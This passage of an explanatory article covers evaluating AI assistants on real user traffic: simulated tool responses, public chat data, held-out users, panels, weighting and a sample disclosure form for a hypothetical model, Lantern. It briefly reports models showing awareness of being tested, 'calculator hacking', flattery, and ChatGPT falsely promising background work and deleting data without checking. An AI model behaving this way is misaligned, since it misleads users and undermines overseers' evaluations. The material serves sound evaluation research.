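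Tasks that involve tools are harder to simulate. Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the tools' responses in coding tasks, and a judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. When they gave the simulator the original conversation, the matching code and other records, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 42.6% for a similar test on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra still received fewer flags than Sol when OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed such awareness.

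### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used the public WildChat dataset instead in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They had newer OpenAI models write the last reply in about 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024, then compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT. In Williams and colleagues' version of the test, WildChat was less accurate than recent private logs, with an average error of 2.44-fold against 1.75-fold. It still correctly predicted, 64% of the time, which of two models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing.

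WildChat did much worse on six categories linked to agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably inflate that figure, since Sheahan and Carroll also report an average error of only 3.6-fold across eight categories that include these six. It still makes sense that WildChat did worse on agentic work, because about two-thirds of its conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. An auditor could use WildChat to check how an assistant chats, but would need other data to check how it edits files or books travel.

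Outside auditors also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only slightly, from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled errors for concealed uncertainty.

### What carries over to training

Both studies tested a way of evaluating models. Neither trained a model on the prompts, so they can't show that a set which forecasts failures well will also produce a better assistant. Forecasts need ordinary requests in the proportions found in real traffic, whereas a training set may deliberately include far more messages expressing suicidal thoughts. A few hundred examples may also be enough to estimate a failure rate but too few to teach a model to avoid the failure.

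Recent conversations with the same product represented the next few months' use better than public conversations that were two or three years old, which is a reason to prefer the recent ones for training as well. More direct evidence comes from Meta, which found that a model trained on its latest traffic did better than one trained on older traffic.

A developer can also use this procedure by writing down what it expects from a model trained on its prompts, comparing that prediction with a simple alternative such as no change, and publishing the predictions that turn out wrong. It needs to test the model on separate prompts, because a model usually does better on prompts it has trained on.

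### Held-out users

Lantern's team sets aside 3,000 random accounts before it draws any training prompts, and takes one test message from each. If the team split by message instead, a woman could have 20 messages in the training data and another in the test, and the model could do well on the test because it had been trained on messages about her job and in her style. The team also removes test messages that nearly match a training prompt, such as a form letter that two people both sent.

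It then has both versions of Lantern answer the test messages and breaks down the results:

| Test messages | Good answers, Lantern 2 | Good answers, Lantern 3 |
|---|---|---|
| English (2,700) | 80% | 84% |
| Swahili (300) | 70% | 64% |
| All (3,000) | 79% | 82% |

The average improved by three points while results in Swahili got worse by six. If the team treats the two versions' results as independent, the standard error of the Swahili change is about 3.8 points, so the drop could be chance. With 1,200 Swahili messages, the standard error would be 1.9 points. Before drawing conclusions, the team should have Swahili speakers check some of the grades, because an AI grader that reads Swahili badly could produce the same pattern.

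The team should also break down the results by type of request, since the drop might come entirely from formal letters. But the more groups it examines, the more false alarms it will get. OpenAI used a 10% significance test for GPT-5.6 without correcting for the number of categories. Such a test would flag about two of 20 groups even if nothing had really changed. The team should name the groups it cares most about in advance and use new prompts to retest any others that look bad.

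### An outside panel

Held-out users all come from the team's log, so the team also needs people from outside it. It can't use the 1,500 newcomers, because they supplied training prompts. It recruits 400 other adults from its target population, including people who have no account or who refuse to let a company train on their requests. Some of those who refuse may agree to a test if the company promises to use their requests for nothing else.

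Suppose the panel's members write in whichever language they prefer, 40% choose Swahili, and Lantern 3 answers 71% of their requests well, 11 points below its result for held-out users. If the panel differed from those users only in language, its figure would be 0.6 × 84 + 0.4 × 64, or 76%, so language explains about six points of the gap. The other five are about twice the standard error of the panel's result, so the panel probably differs in other ways too. Somebody should read the requests that Lantern 3 answered badly.

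### Other weights and other months

The panel also raises the question of how much Swahili should count. If it makes up a share s of the target population's requests, the change in the average from Lantern 2 to Lantern 3 is

4(1 − s) − 6s = 4 − 10s

Lantern 3 is three points better at the log's share of 10%. The gain disappears at the panel's share of 40%, and above that Lantern 3 is worse. Recalculating the results under each plausible set of weights takes almost no work, because the model's answers stay the same. If the preferred version depends on the weights, the developer should say so and explain its choice. Testing the effect of a different mix in training takes more work, because the team has to train another copy of the model, though a small one may be enough for a first look.

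The team should also vary the dates. It can draw one set from June to August and another from September to November, then see which better predicts the failure rates in December. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though OpenAI had also changed the models' instructions during those weeks. A single short window is therefore risky. Lantern's September-to-November log may contain too many questions about school exams and too few about planting for the rains that begin in March.

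### Searching for unknown failures

These checks measure failures that have already been defined. To find others, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that starts from users' reactions. AI judges look for conversations in which the user becomes more upset or frustrated, then work out whether ChatGPT caused it and quote the evidence. Software groups the diagnoses into common themes. Conversations in which the user became more upset or frustrated were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models.

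In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup, and its code deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user complained. In another case, ChatGPT promised to keep working in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. More capable judges found more of the real problems and raised fewer false alarms.

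This search is more likely to find failures that annoy people. A user who receives flattery or a confident wrong answer about a rash may be happy with it, and one who gives up without replying leaves no reaction to study. The team should therefore run the same judges on a random sample of conversations. It should also search simulated replies before release, as OpenAI does. Williams and colleagues report that this would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out.

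Even a large search can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues calculated that with 700,000 replies, they could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only if these occurred in more than about three of every 100,000 replies, assuming that their search catches anything that occurs at least ten times. Finding rarer failures requires deliberately sampling dangerous requests more often.

For each new failure, Lantern's team should check whether the prompt set contains the kind of request that led to it. If the set has no ambiguous requests to delete data, the model has had no training in checking with the user before it acts on them.

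### A disclosure form for Lantern 3

A developer can publish the results of these checks without releasing anyone's messages. The form below uses Lantern's earlier figures and some new invented ones.

| Entry | Lantern 3 | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Adults in Kenya who will use Lantern between March 2027 and February 2028, each counting equally | "Our users", with no dates or unit |
| Sources | 13,500 prompts from present users, 4,500 from 1,500 newcomers, 2,000 about serious harm | A list of sources without numbers |
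| Dates | Logs from September to November 2026 | Old prompts kept because the answers are already paid for |
| People missing from the pool | 525 of every 1,000 in the target, including 130 who refuse training use and 100 without accounts | No estimate of refusals |
| Effect on health requests | 8% of requests in the pool, an estimated 10.8% to 12.2% in the target | One exact figure for people nobody has surveyed |
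| Selection | One message per account; the most active 5% supply 5.1% of present users' prompts | A cap per user with no period given |
| Weights | None; the newcomers' 4,500 prompts are worth about 3,200 from different people | A large set with a small effective sample size |
| Mix in training | Newcomers supply 24.6% of the prompts in update batches, serious-harm prompts excluded | Figures for the file only |
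| Invented prompts | Experts wrote 900 of the 2,000 about serious harm | Invented prompts in estimates of real-world rates |
| Previous model's influence | Swahili is 10% of logged requests and 40% of the panel's | Users rarely ask for something that outsiders want |
| Held-out users | Good answers to 84% of English and 64% of Swahili requests (Lantern 2: 80% and 70%) | An average that hides a group's decline |
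| Outside panel | Good answers to 71% of requests from 400 people | A panel made up of existing users |
| Other weights | No overall gain if Swahili is 40% of requests | Results under one set of weights |
| Forecast for December | Typical error 1.4-fold; 1.5-fold from repeating the previous rate | No comparison with a simple forecast |
| Unknown failures | 31 kinds found, four from requests that the set lacks | A search based only on complaints |
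| Decision | Release delayed while the team collects and tests more Swahili prompts | A bad result with no response |
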